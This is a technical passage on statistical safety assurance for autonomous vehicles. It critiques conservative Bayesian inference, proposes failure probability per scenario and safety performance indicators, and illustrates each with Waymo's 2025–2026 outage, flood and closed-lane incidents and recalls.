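CBI also doesn't protect against a change in the mix of conditions, because it still assumes one rate for all of them. Popov compared CBI with his own model on the 500 accident-free miles. The next table gives the confidence that the accident rate is below each of three limits.

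| Limit per mile | Before the 500 miles | One rate, full prior | CBI as published | Separate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.002 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 53.6% | 36.1% |
| 0.003 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 76.3% |

The CBI figure of 92.6% cannot be a guaranteed minimum, because the full prior also starts with 82.1% confidence in that limit and ends lower, at 91.2%. The published calculation sets the favourable rate to 0.001 in every row, but the least favourable value for it is the limit itself. With that correction, CBI leaves the confidence at 41.2% and 82.1%. The model with separate conditions still gives lower confidence in every row, so Popov's main criticism holds.

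CBI can give extremely pessimistic results after only a few events. If the fleet in the example instead has two accidents in the 500 miles, the confidence CBI gives in the 0.001 limit drops from 2.8% to about one in a million, while Popov's model gives 2.2%. The least favourable prior now places the good rate at the floor of 0.00001, at which two accidents in 500 miles would be almost impossible. Raising the floor to 0.0001 would increase the confidence about a hundredfold, so the result here depends mostly on the floor, an input few people would think to question.

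### Failure probability per scenario

Makers can reduce their reliance on road mileage by testing scenarios, many of them synthetic. Popov objects that scenario testing, as makers now use it, gives no statistical confidence that anyone could convert into expected losses. It also assumes that a limited set of scenarios covers the risks on the road. Zhao, Popov, Strigini and colleagues argued in 2025 that scenario coverage does not give the residual risk, and proposed measuring the probability of failure per scenario instead.

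If a vehicle has passed tests in 99 of the 100 scenario types in a catalogue, coverage is 99% whether the missing type makes up one scenario in twenty or one in a million. The tests may also provide little evidence about the covered types. If a vehicle passes ten independent tests of one type, its failure probability in that type could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The failure probability per scenario is the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. Like the exit rate, it is a weighted sum:

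P(failure per scenario) = Σ P(type) · P(failure | type)

The weights matter because testers choose hard cases. Suppose the system fails 4 of 1,000 hard cut-in tests and 1 of 1,000 easy ones. The raw failure rate is 5/2,000, or 0.0025. If 5% of cut-ins on the road are hard, the weighted rate is 0.05 × 0.004 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00115. In a district where half of all cut-ins are hard, the weighted rate is 0.0025, the same as the raw rate.

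The bound needs a separate term for scenarios of kinds missing from the catalogue. If these make up 0.25% of all scenarios and each one counts as a failure, the bound rises from 0.00115 to about 0.0036, so the unseen kinds contribute more than twice as much as all the tested ones. An engineer can convert the bound into failures per hour by multiplying it by the number of scenarios the vehicle meets in an hour, which again depends on where it drives.

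### Power cuts, floods and closed lanes

Waymo's recent incidents show that exposure, detection and response can fail in different ways. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation first. Some cars froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage affected nearly one-third of the city. According to Waymo's account, reprinted by CleanTechnica as *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed some responses.

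Waymo had planned for a single dark signal, but thousands at once overloaded a fallback that depended on people. As an invented example, if remote staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour, 100 requests cause almost no delay, but 3,000 an hour add 1,800 to the queue every hour. A value of m measured on isolated requests would not apply on such a day. Exits that cluster in time are therefore more dangerous than the same number spread over a year.

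On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected floodwater but failed to respond properly and drove on. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's report shows that Waymo restricted operation on the day of the event, through weather-related controls and map changes, and decided on the recall four days later. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo submitted the report in May.

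Limiting exposure also proved difficult. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On 18 November it paused service in San Francisco after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The cars got stuck even though Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, in the incident registry The Machine Record).

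NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

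The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which involved a collision or injury. On 5 November three cars entered the same construction zone, and on 6 November another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere the same day.

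Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy. The other was for officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

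These counts can't be turned into an exposure rate because the 11 incidents in 40 days are only the failures. Exposure is the number of closed lanes the cars approached, including those they handled correctly, and neither the June filing nor the reports on the November recall give that number. If the cars met 1,100 closures, they failed at 1% of them, but if they met 110,000, they failed at 0.01%.

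We also can't tell from the counts whether the June update worked. Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The cars may have encountered many more closures in October than in May, so their failure rate per closure could have fallen while the number of incidents stayed high. The incidents are also clustered. The 13 in the June filing happened on three days, so an interval that treats them as independent would be far too narrow.

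### Safety performance indicators

A safety case needs to reveal such problems before a regulator does. The safety standard UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. An SPI is a measurement tied to one claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds. The share of exits that the vehicle fails to detect can therefore be an SPI, but total miles driven is not one.

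The invented indicators below cover the parts of an estimate of unseen conditions.

| Claim | Indicator | What triggers a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Storms affect at most 10% of trips | Share of trips in storms, by city and month | The share, or next season's forecast, exceeds 10% |
| Exits occur on at most 0.4% of storm trips | Exits per storm trip, according to weather records | A count with less than a 1% chance if the claim is true |
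| The vehicle detects at least 90% of exits | Missed exits, found by independent records or random review | The same test |
| The fallback is safe in at least 99% of exits | Outcomes of fallbacks during real exits, without false alarms | The same test |
| Remote staff answer within 30 seconds | Longest wait in the busiest hour | Any longer wait |
| The catalogue includes every common kind of condition | New kinds per 10,000 trips | More than the unseen-mass estimate allows |

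A statistical threshold can be slow to detect a real change. In a month with 2,000 storm trips, a rate of 0.4% predicts 8 exits. Chance alone would produce 16 or more in 0.8% of such months, so 16 is a reasonable threshold. But if the true rate has doubled, the expected count is 16, and the count will reach the threshold in only about half of such months. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but raise more false alarms. Even at 0.8% each, twenty independent monthly indicators would produce a false alarm about every six months. If most of the storm trips come from one or two storms, false alarms will be more frequent, and the maker should base the threshold on the variation between storms.

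Indicators for the mix of conditions should be separate from indicators for the exit rate within each class. If total exits rise from 18 to 49 per 100,000 trips, storms may have become more common, which requires reweighting, or storms of the same kind may exceed the ODD's limit more often, which requires new data.

Popov notes that periodic safety reviews in other industries often happen once a year or less, and that waiting that long to respond to early signs of danger is risky. He also describes a continuing debate about which signs, such as near misses, to use. Near misses provide more data than crashes, but a maker has to show that they predict the failures it cares about. In the earlier paper, he says that a maker who records the mix of conditions as an indicator should also use it in the estimate.

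Some events should trigger a revision without any statistical test. These include the first encounter with an unlisted kind of condition, a hazard that the vehicle detects but drives into anyway, and a repeat of an event that an update should have prevented. Waymo's violations involving stopped school buses, which led to a recall, are an example of a repeat. Most of the violations that the regulator is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times.

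### Revising the estimate and the ODD after a surprise

A single unexpected event may barely change the bound. After 100,000 independent trips without a certain kind of event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.00003 per trip. If the event happens on the next trip, the bound rises to about 0.000047. The event matters more as evidence that some assumption behind the estimate was wrong, and the maker has to find out which.

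The first step is to restrict operation, as Waymo did on the day of the San Antonio flood. Investigators then have to determine whether the event was an ODD exit, a data gap, an unlisted kind of condition, or a familiar condition that the vehicle handled badly. After the San Antonio flood, m should be lower. When a car fails to recognise a closed lane, s should be lower if the ODD excludes closed lanes, and the in-scope failure rate should be higher if the ODD includes them.

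If the condition is new to the list, labellers should search the old recordings, which may contain earlier examples under another name. Engineers can then recount the log with the new list. Suppose labellers search 100,000 trips and find 6 flooded streets that they had filed under "wet road". The estimated rate is then 0.00006 per trip, with an upper bound of about 0.00012, and the developers have six recordings to test the detector with. Labellers should search the whole log, because searching only the weeks around the surprise would exaggerate the rate.

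Narrowing the ODD changes which conditions count as out of scope, but it changes the risk on the road only if the vehicle then avoids the excluded conditions. Suppose 20 trips in a million meet a flooded fast road. If the maker excludes these roads from the written ODD but does nothing else, all 20 trips become ODD exits and the out-of-scope probability rises by 0.00002. If weather controls also keep the cars away on 18 of those trips, the probability rises by only 0.000002, and the fallback has to handle the other two. The maker should check the controls against flood records, including records of floods that began after a car had set off.

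Restoring a condition to the ODD requires evidence collected in that condition. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it approaches, testing has to include about 3,000 approaches with no entries. Miles on open freeway do not count. Waymo has continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, which can provide these approaches without carrying passengers. If the test car encountered 20 independent closures a night, 3,000 approaches would take 150 nights, and a software update that changed how the car responds to closures would restart the count.
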